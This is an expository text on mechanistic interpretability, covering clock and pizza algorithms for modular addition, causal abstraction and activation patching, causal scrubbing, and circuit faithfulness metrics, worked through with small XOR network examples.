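The extra factor in the pizza formula creates a weakness. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre. But the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, so the midpoint does not determine the sum. On a circle with an odd number of points, such as 59, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually is not on another.

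Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from the formulas. Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a with how it responds to small changes in the embedding of b. The two responses should be the same in the pizza, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings, but they generally differ in the clock. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the pizza because the pizza's scores depend on that difference. The table compares one network of each kind.

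| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

Distance irrelevance can be computed from a network's full list of scores, without access to its interior. A tester can therefore distinguish the two networks by their scores, though not by their answers, so the extent to which behaviour underdetermines mechanism depends partly on how much behaviour the tester records. Even so, nobody would have known which pattern to look for in the scores without first working out the two algorithms.

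Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention, and the results shifted fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased. Both algorithms need embeddings that lie on circles, but only about 34% of the trained one-layer transformers had them. In others the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study.

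### One scheme or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, and so are not really rivals. The exact theorem says that remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each hidden unit responds to a set of answers that are close together on its circle. Each set is too large to identify the correct answer alone, but sets from several circles overlap there. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of P, and their trained clocks, pizzas and ordinary feedforward networks fit that pattern.

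Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) go further and argue that both designs learn the same algorithm with the same geometry. They examined the units tuned to a single frequency in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the clock network had added the angles by this point, its data points should have formed a circle. Both networks' points instead formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which input pair activated each unit most. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the designs with normal and constant attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

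This is good evidence that the published clock network was more like a pizza than Zhong and colleagues thought, but it does not show that the two designs are identical. The distance between them on gradient symmetry was 0.775, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label a very strong difference, and some units in the networks with normal attention respond directly to the summed angle. The disagreement is partly about the level of detail. Both designs seem to place the numbers on circles and combine the evidence from several of them, but only one multiplies the two embeddings, and only to some extent.

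Networks can also share an algorithm but spread it differently over their units. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31, using many different learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same circle-based computation, and distance irrelevance in their checks was about 0.98, well on the clock's side. To measure how many units took part, they computed

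(Σ a)² / Σ a²,

where a is the size of a unit's outgoing weights. This equals the number of units if all contribute equally, and 1 if only one contributes. Standard training gave 154. A modified rule that equalised the learning signal across units gave 254, at a cost of about two percentage points of test accuracy. An account that names the units involved would have to differ between these networks, while one that names only the algorithm would not.

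The random starting weights also matter. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) shows that frequencies compete within each unit during training, and that which one dominates depends on each frequency's initial strength and phase alignment in that unit. The same unit can therefore learn different frequencies in different runs.

The method of analysis can also make mechanisms appear to differ. Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime appeared to use every frequency, which suggested an algorithm quite unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. Modulo 7, for example, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. With a transform suited to multiplication,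 a small set of frequencies appears, and the network turns out to be adding exponents on a circle.

Even if this work shows that training nearly always produces one scheme for modular addition, the underdetermination argument will still stand. The finding would be evidence that the next network uses that scheme, raising the prior probability, but that evidence would come from examining the insides of earlier networks, and the new network's correct answers would add nothing to it.

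### Brackets, linear networks, pictures and orbits

Researchers can deliberately produce different mechanisms for the same task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that first learns several readable programs for one task. Researchers inspect the programs to check that they differ, then train transformers with two to six layers to carry out the steps of a chosen program. Ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms for the same task, and researchers have found this in tasks that have little to do with arithmetic.

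Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings such as "[()]", where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. The textbook method keeps a stack, a list of open brackets from which the latest is removed first. A network that worked this way should attend to the last unmatched bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that reached at least 97% accuracy, and most did not show the pattern. They also proved that optimal prediction does not require it. If the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, the main requirement for optimal prediction at any length is that matched pairs cancel out in the second layer. Even attention spread evenly over all the brackets can meet this requirement. Attention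 patterns are internal evidence, so the result is also a reason not to infer a mechanism from one component.

In networks without non-linear units, simple algebra shows why different hidden activations can produce the same outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, which compute y = W2·W1·x, where W1 and W2 are tables of weights. For any invertible table G, replacing W1 with G·W1 and W2 with W2·G⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W1·x to G·W1·x but leaves every output the same. For example, a network that returns its two inputs unchanged could hold x1 and x2 in its hidden units, or it could hold 10·x1 and 0.1·x2 and undo the scaling with its output weights. In the first version, the activation vectors for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from the vector for (0, 0). In the second, the distances are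 10 and 0.1, which matters for any method that groups inputs by the distance between their activation vectors.

Braun and colleagues also found that networks computing different functions can have similar hidden representations, and their simulations extended the analysis to nonlinear networks. They found that hidden representations can vary less for a given function when the network must tolerate noise in its weights. In the example, a small error in the output weight attached to 10·x1 changes the output ten times as much as the same error in the first version.

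Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so its behaviour on the task is a single image. Researchers can also display each hidden unit's values as an image to see how the network builds the picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors chose pictures they liked and the software bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them. Kumar and colleagues conventionally trained other networks to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the internal representations were very different. The Picbreeder networks tended to build a picture from meaningful parts. In a network that drew a skull, for instance, changing one weight could open the mouth. In the conventionally trained networks,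 the parts were fragmented and mixed together. The study covers only a handful of pictures in a toy domain, so it shows how much networks with the same output can differ internally, but not how often they do.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts the paths of planets has learned Newtonian mechanics, which explains those paths by a force that weakens with the square of distance. The transformer predicted the paths very accurately. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of data about forces, and searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions. The formula made no physical sense. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), reports that the failure persisted with a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and 20 billion tokens, or small pieces, of training data. It compares such a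 network to Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits before Newton explained them by a force. An ellipse fitted to past positions can predict the next one without reference to any force. The test is good reason to doubt that the transformer relied on Newton's law, but it does not establish what the transformer did instead.

### When outputs reveal the weights

Some theorems seem to contradict the underdetermination argument. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann considered networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. He proved that if no unit is redundant, the network's outputs over all possible inputs determine its weights, except that one can reorder the hidden units or reverse the sign of a unit's bias and all its weights without changing the outputs. With two hidden units, eight versions of the network therefore give the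 same outputs. *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023) credits Charles Fefferman with an early result, from 1994, on recovering a network's structure and weights from its outputs.

Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the idea into a practical method. The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks where some unit switches on or off. Network B's output has a crease along the line x1 + x2 = 1. The line's direction shows that some unit gives both inputs equal weight, and its position shows that unit's bias relative to the weights. In deeper networks, the creases from later layers bend where they cross those from earlier layers, and the bends show how the units are connected. Rolnick and Kording's algorithm finds the creases by querying the network, and it worked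 on trained and untrained networks. They also proved that the full arrangement of flat pieces often determines a network's architecture, weights and biases, up to changes that don't affect its output.

These results show that behaviour can sometimes reveal a mechanism. But they concern precisely recorded outputs for inputs chosen freely from a continuous range, whereas a fidelity score comes from a sample of realistic cases. The creases that distinguish Network C from Network A lie where the inputs stop being positive, so a tester who tries only positive inputs will not find them. A network for modular addition accepts only whole numbers, so its users can't vary the inputs smoothly across a crease. Even where the method applies, it can require many queries. Rolnick and Kording's algorithm did, and it still did not recover the exact architecture, according to the 2023 paper on reverse engineering.

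Redundant units are another reason equal behaviour does not fix the mechanism. Suppose someone adds two identical hidden units to Network A and gives them opposite output weights. Their contributions cancel on every input, so the network behaves as before, although the two units are part of its mechanism. Sussmann's theorem assumes there are no such units, but large trained networks may well contain them.

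The theorems also give only a list of weights. Nanda and colleagues had every weight of their network from the start and still had to work out that it was adding angles. The theorems identify a network only among others of the same kind, so they do not make a decision tree a description of the network, even if the tree matches its behaviour perfectly.

### Errors and response times

Pylyshyn thought that behaviour could provide evidence of strong equivalence if psychologists looked at more than whether answers were correct. Someone who multiplies by repeated addition should take longer as the multiplier grows, whereas someone using long multiplication should slow down only as the number of digits grows. Patterns of error can also be evidence, because different procedures tend to fail on different problems.

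Response times help much less with neural networks. A feedforward network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever its input, so an easy question takes as long as a hard one. Response times do vary for language models that write out intermediate steps, but they reflect only how much text the model writes, because each word still comes from the same fixed calculation.

Errors are more useful. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the midpoint formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. But they had to remove most of the embedding to produce these errors, because the intact networks made none. Errors in an intact network can rule out an account that implies different errors, but they can't confirm an account over a rival that implies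 the same errors. Anyone who appeals to errors or response times has already accepted that matching answers are not enough.

### Simplicity

If two accounts fit the outputs equally well, it seems natural to prefer the simpler one, which in Bayesian terms means giving it a higher prior probability. Training sometimes gives a reason to do this. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero. They attribute the disappearance of the memorised answers to weight decay, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights. Someone who knew this could reasonably have considered a lookup table unlikely before examining the network.

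But "simple" can mean small weights, few active units, few layers or a short description in English, and a network can have some of these without the others. Block's machine, for example, has a very short description but an enormous memory. In the networks for modular multiplication, the same weights looked complicated under one transform and simple under another.

Training does not always favour the simpler mechanism either. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, a task that one attention layer can handle. They varied only the starting weights, keeping the order of the training data fixed. All the trained networks sorted perfectly at that length. Removing the second attention layer left some networks fully accurate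 and reduced the others to about zero accuracy, so the first group had learned a one-stage method and the second a two-stage method.

Only the two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close together, and the one-stage networks failed on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists. Such runs are so rare in random lists of 16 that these failures did not show up in the measured accuracy. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the one-stage networks handled longer lists better than the two-stage networks did.

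Someone who preferred the simplest explanation would have concluded that every sorting network uses the one-stage method, since one stage is enough for the task. That conclusion would have been wrong for some of the networks, and accuracy on lists of 16 could not have shown which ones. Defending the preference for simplicity would require evidence about what this kind of training usually produces. Gatmiry and colleagues obtained such evidence by removing a layer and running the networks again.

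## Recovering the mechanism: what the claim means and how it is tested

Gatmiry and colleagues carried out an intervention when they removed a layer and ran their networks again. Interventions can test a structural approximation because an account of a network's internal steps implies what should happen when those steps change. If a network stores a sum and uses it later, overwriting that sum should change the output by a predictable amount.

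### The claim in exact terms

A structural approximation pairs an algorithm with a mapping from each of the algorithm's variables to the part of the network that holds it. The approximation is true of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores the result in a group of units L, and then adds z. To test this, they run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations in L, which should represent 9. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3) but overwrite L with the recorded activations. If S is set to 9, the hypothesized algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also return 12.

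One such success proves little. If L held y + z instead, the same swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. The claim therefore requires

C[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a)

for every pair of inputs a and a′. Here C is the algorithm and N is the network. Both run on a, except that S and L take the values they would have on a′.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general condition that covers any number of variables:

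τ(Solve(N_I)) = Solve(C_ω(I)).

I is an intervention on the network, and Solve gives the values of all the variables after the run. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The condition is that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. An algorithm that meets this condition for every intervention that ω covers is a causal abstraction of the network. In the basic version, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of units in the network, no unit belongs to two groups, and some units may belong to none.

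The XOR networks show how a claim can fail. One algorithm computes how far x1 exceeds x2 and how far x2 exceeds x1, then adds the two amounts. It is a causal abstraction of Network A, with one variable for each hidden unit. It is not a causal abstraction of Network B under any interpretation of B's hidden units, because their activations are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the algorithm's variables have different values for those inputs.

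Large networks rarely meet the condition exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. It needs a measure of similarity, Sim, and a probability distribution P over interventions. If we summarise the results by their average, the score is

E[Sim(τ(Solve(N_I)), Solve(C_ω(I)))], with I drawn from P.

A common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps like the one above after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as a degree of approximation. However, this measure is based only on final outputs, and like fidelity, it depends on which cases the experimenter samples.

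Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's fidelity measure is a special case of the same formula, in which the only permitted intervention is choosing an input. A functional approximation has to match the network when someone changes the input, and a structural approximation also has to match it when someone changes the interior directly.

### How much a claim says

A claim can meet the condition and still give very little information about the mechanism. Suppose someone proposes that the hidden layer as a whole encodes whether the inputs differ, and that the output unit outputs that answer. This is true of both XOR networks. Every signal passes through the hidden layer, so replacing all of the layer's values with those from another input produces the other input's output. The test cannot fail if the network's outputs are correct, so it gives no information beyond the truth table.

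Two finer claims about a network's algorithm can agree on every input and differ only after an intervention. In Network A, h1 and h2 are never both positive, so "add the two values" and "return 1 if either is positive" give the same output on all four inputs. If we run A on (1, 0) but set h2 to 1, its value on (0, 1), both units hold 1 and the output is 2. The first algorithm also gives 2, but the second gives 1. The second is still acceptable as a coarser account that distinguishes only zero from positive outputs.

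An abstraction can simplify a network too much. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. It has Network A's two hidden units and a third that holds x1 + x2, and its output is half their total. On (1, 3) the units hold 0, 2 and 4, so the output is 3. They reduce this network to an algorithm that checks which number is larger and returns it, and present the result as an exact abstraction. The algorithm matches the network on every ordinary run, but not under intervention. If we keep the input (1, 3) but give the first two units the values 1 and 0 that they have on (2, 1), the network returns 2.5. The algorithm, set to treat x1 as larger, returns 1. The results differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the inputs, while the algorithm keeps only which input is larger.

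### Marr, Craver and Creel

Geiger and colleagues place such accounts at Marr's algorithmic level, between a system's input-output behaviour and its low-level details. But Marr's levels classify descriptions by the question they answer, so a description can be at the algorithmic level and still be false, as "Network B compares its inputs" is. A network can also have several true structural approximations at the algorithmic level, some more detailed than others. A functional approximation differs from an account at Marr's computational level, which also explains why the system computes what it does.

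The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes models that save the phenomena, by reproducing what a system does, from models that describe the mechanism at work. This is close to the distinction between functional and structural approximation. Freedman's formula, the sum of the inputs minus twice the smaller one, reproduces what Network A does but refers to quantities that A never computes. Craver's standard for a full mechanistic explanation is stricter than the one used here. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), it requires every causally relevant part and operation to be included, with no gaps. A structural approximation may omit parts if it is accurate at its stated level of detail.

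Creel distinguishes functional, structural and run transparency. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run of a program, with particular hardware and data. Someone who has a true structural approximation has functional transparency, because they know the algorithm at the approximation's level of detail, and the mapping gives them some structural transparency too. But they may have no run transparency, since a rounding error on one chip could alter an output without making their account of the algorithm wrong.

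Creel doubted that a map of a network's components would help much, because neurons are so small, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers can work with larger units, such as groups of neurons or patterns of activation. This reply is good but incomplete, because researchers then need evidence that they have chosen the right units.

### Is a network a mechanism at all?

Some philosophers would object that neural networks are not genuine mechanisms, because h2, unlike a heart valve, is usually not a physical part with a location. The computer multiplies tables of numbers, and its chip need not contain a component that corresponds to h2. The exceptions are rare machines whose physical nodes match the network's units one to one. Rabiza connects this objection to Craver's demand for completeness, since a network is an abstract specification that omits how a machine implements it.

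Rabiza first replies that the description of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which omits physical details but still constrains them. For example, any machine that runs Network B must be able to keep two hidden values distinct. Rabiza's second reply is that computing systems are functional mechanisms, which people identify by what their parts do rather than what they are made of. A Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes on a tape, has organised parts that explain its computations even if nobody builds it.

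Anyone who gives the sketch reply concedes that the explanation is incomplete. The functional reply is more persuasive here because the claims are about the program. Changing the number stored for h2 changes the output in the same way on any machine that runs the program correctly. A critic can still reserve the word "mechanism" for physical systems, but doing so would not change the result of any experiment described below.

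### Ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites the part's value with one that carries no information about that input, lets the later parts compute as usual, and compares the new output with the original. The table shows what happens to the XOR networks when h2 is fixed at 0 or at its mean over the four inputs, which is 0.25 in both networks.

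| Input | Correct output | A, h2 = 0 | A, h2 = 0.25 | B, h2 = 0 | B, h2 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.5 |

With h2 set to 0, Network A fails only on (0, 1) and Network B only on (1, 1). This fits the accounts of the two mechanisms, in which A needs h2 only when x2 is larger than x1 and B needs it only when the count exceeds one. With h2 set to its mean, neither network gives an exactly correct output for any input.

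Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compare the replacement values researchers use. Zeros and random noise can push a network into states far from those it normally enters. The mean, or a value taken from another input, keeps it closer to its usual states. These two replacements also preserve whatever is the same for all inputs, such as a language model's general knowledge of grammar, and remove only what varies.

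Ablation can show that a network uses a part but, as Geiger and colleagues point out, it does not show how the network uses it. The columns for h2 = 0 show which input each network gets wrong without h2, but they don't explain why it gets that input wrong.

### Activation patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching replaces a part's value with the value it takes on another input. Miller and colleagues count this as a kind of ablation, while Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. To test an algorithm with it, researchers proceed as follows:

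1. Run the network on a source input and record the value of the chosen part.
2. Run the network on a base input, overwriting that part with the recorded value.
3. Make the matching swap between the same two inputs in the algorithm.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Take (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap h2. In Network A, h2 is 0 on both inputs, so the output stays at 1. In Network B, h2 rises from 0 to 1, and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The comparing algorithm implies 1 and the counting algorithm implies −1, so this single swap distinguishes two networks that agree on all four inputs.

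The four inputs give 16 ways to pair a base with a source. If we test the comparing algorithm on Network B by swapping h2 in each pair, the algorithm's output matches the network's in only 6, an interchange intervention accuracy of 37.5%. In four of those six, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and repeats an ordinary test. The algorithm's fidelity to B on the four inputs is 100%.

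*Causal Abstraction* includes a larger example, a hand-built network that receives two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The network passed every test. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the same task, the algorithm was not visible in its weights because the variables were spread over shared units. They had to rotate the space of activations to find a direction for each variable. This freedom to choose the mapping makes a match easier to find, and with enough freedom almost any algorithm might fit.

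For networks trained on language, researchers usually have to search for the mapping and then test a sample of swaps. Geiger, Lu and colleagues did this in 2021 with two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A network built on the language model BERT got 88.5% of a hard test set right, and an LSTM, an older design, got 46.3%. The proposed algorithm compares matching words, then matching phrases, and so on up to whole sentences. The swaps indicated that the BERT network carried out part of this algorithm but revealed no such structure in the LSTM.

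The same study explains why being able to read information out of a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Suppose we give Network A a third hidden unit that holds x1 and has an output weight of 0. A probe could read x1 from this unit perfectly, but swapping the unit's value would never change the output.

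Interchange interventions use only values that the network itself produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks than allowing any value. The network's overall state can still be abnormal, however. The swap that made Network A output 2 combined two ordinary values in a way that no binary input does. Such combinations help distinguish adding from either-or, but an algorithm can fail on them even if it describes every ordinary run correctly.

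Researchers can also patch a connection instead of a part, so that only one later part receives the changed value. In a transformer, where one part may affect many later ones, this isolates the effect along one route. It makes no difference in the XOR networks, because each hidden unit feeds a single output.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a mechanism as a claim about which activations can be replaced without changing the network's behaviour. The experimenter makes many of these replacements at random and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

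Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 depends only on how many inputs are 1, and h2 only on whether both are. Then for the input (0, 1), h1 can take its value from either (0, 1) or (1, 0), since both contain a single 1, and h2 can take its value from any input except (1, 1). The experimenter chooses the two sources independently, computes the output from the resulting values, and repeats this for the other inputs. In larger networks, the procedure works backwards from the output through every layer, and parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive values from inputs chosen at random without restriction.

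Network B gives the right output for every permitted combination, but network A often fails to. For example, if h1 takes its value from the input (0, 1) and h2 from (0, 0), both are 0, and A returns 0 where it should return 1. Averaged over the four inputs, two thirds of A's scrubbed outputs are correct, and the incorrect third is evidence against the hypothesis.

Geiger and colleagues note that the method uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. It therefore checks that supposedly harmless replacements are harmless, but not that other replacements cause the harm they should. A hypothesis in which every unit depends on the exact input allows no real replacements, so it always passes. A good score is stronger evidence for a hypothesis that allows a wide range of replacements.

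### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers studying a large language model often begin by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they think carries out one behaviour. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Attention heads are parallel parts of an attention layer, and each head moves information between words.

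They judged the circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Write F(X) for performance on the task when only the parts in X work normally and the experimenter ablates the rest. For a network N and a circuit K, the criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** F(K) is close to F(N).
- **Completeness:** for every set J of parts in K, F(K without J) is close to F(N without J).
- **Minimality:** for every part v in K, there is some set J of other parts in K such that also removing v from "K without J" clearly changes performance.

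Completeness matters because networks can contain backups, which take over only if the main part fails. A circuit that omits the backup can be perfectly faithful, but removing the main part would disable the circuit while the whole network kept working. The set J in the definition of minimality deals with a similar problem. If two parts can stand in for each other, removing one has an effect only after the other has been removed.

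Wang and colleagues concluded that the criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later applied statistical tests to six published circuits. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for minimality. In two of the six, however, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model, so these two contained many connections they did not need.

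Even a circuit that met all three criteria would only identify the parts responsible for a behaviour. Explaining what those parts compute also requires an algorithm and a mapping. Researchers can test such an explanation by using it to rebuild the mechanism. Rabiza describes a study at OpenAI in which researchers worked out how an image classifier detects curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their account. The artificial detectors responded to test images much as the originals did. This is good evidence that the account leaves out little of importance, though the original detectors could still use a different mechanism that produces the same responses.

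### How the score depends on the method

Faithfulness sounds like a property of a circuit, but the number also depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the full network's preference for the correct name the circuit preserved:

100 × (circuit's score for the right name − its score for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full network).

Their circuit scored 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the method and got very different scores, some above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole parts raised the score substantially. Using values from other sentences instead of means generally lowered it, as did ablating at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specified connections at specified positions, gave a median well over 100%, so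 the circuit typically favored the right name more strongly than the full network did.

The score also depends on whether the differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full network's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues found much higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. Scores for individual sentences varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average hid many sentences on which the circuit did not match the network.

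Some of this sensitivity has a reasonable explanation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer built from a known program to compute the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its signal with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing the signal with zeros destroys the positions, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, because the two kinds of ablation test different ideas of what belongs to the task. Earlier researchers had thought three automatic circuit-finding methods imperfect on this example, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

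A faithfulness score means little without a description of the ablation. Researchers have not yet agreed on one standard for such evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unified framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that faithfulness sometimes ranks circuits incorrectly even when the method stays the same. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of containing more of the network. On one set of 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's. On another 100 prompts, they replaced everything outside the circuit with signals from other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full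 network. For one task, comparing years, they counted valid answers instead. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

Geng and colleagues used four tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models, and ten tasks in smaller models with known mechanisms. They made alternative circuits by removing some parts or connections from the known circuit and adding the same number from outside it. Faithfulness scores that also used signals from other prompts misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of alternatives in the language models, depending on the task, and 0.7% to 16.3% in the smaller models.

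The errors were more frequent among circuits found by automatic search. For candidates produced by four widely used search methods, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs in the language models, depending on the method. Two other scoring formulas had broadly similar error rates. Across the different kinds of ablation, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

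Most of the misrankings under this kind of ablation were small. Among the hand-altered circuits in the language models, the median loss from following the score was one percentage point, and only 333 of 2,879 misrankings led to a loss of five points or more. Some disagreement is expected because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. The problem was much more serious with zeros as replacements. On the year-comparison task, faithfulness then misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 points worse.

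Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the signals that the parts inside it receive, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the artificial signals. To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and the new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough. Because they searched specifically for restorations that corrected the ranking, the result shows that replaced signals can cause these errors, but not that restoring signals would improve rankings in general.

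The study counts a circuit as better when its answers match the network's more often, but those answers also come from a circuit running on replaced signals. Matching answers therefore cannot establish that the circuit's parts work as they do in the intact network. After choosing a circuit by either measure, a researcher still needs to propose what its parts compute and test that proposal by intervening on them.

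## How cluster analysis gives an overview of processing

Before researchers can propose what a network's parts compute, they need some idea of which differences between inputs matter inside the network. One of the oldest ways to get this is cluster analysis, which groups points by their distance from one another. Here the points are a layer's activation vectors, and the layer treats two inputs nearly alike if their points lie close together. The result is a processing overview, a summary of which inputs the layer treats alike and which it keeps apart. This summary may not explain the processing it describes.

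### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs and a layer. The overview covers only those inputs, and another layer may group them differently.
2. Run the network on each input and record the layer's activation vector.
3. Average the vectors by category, or keep them single. A few dozen averages make a readable tree, but the researcher has to choose the categories in advance, and averaging hides any variation within them.
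4. Choose a distance. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on how strongly the units respond as well as on which ones respond. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors, so doubling every value in one of them changes nothing. Correlation distance, 1 − r, also ignores each vector's average level.
5. Group the points, usually by hierarchical clustering or k-means.
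6. Label the groups by looking at their members. The labels come from the researcher, and one group may fit several.
7. Check that the groups are stable. If they change with the random start or the sample, they may reflect the analysis more than the network.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every point in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group is left. The merges form a tree, in which the height of each join is the distance between the two groups it merged. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of groups. A linkage rule defines the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each group. Under Ward's rule, each merge is the one that adds least to the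 spread within groups. Single linkage can put distant points in the same group if a chain of near neighbours connects them, whereas complete linkage tends to produce compact groups.

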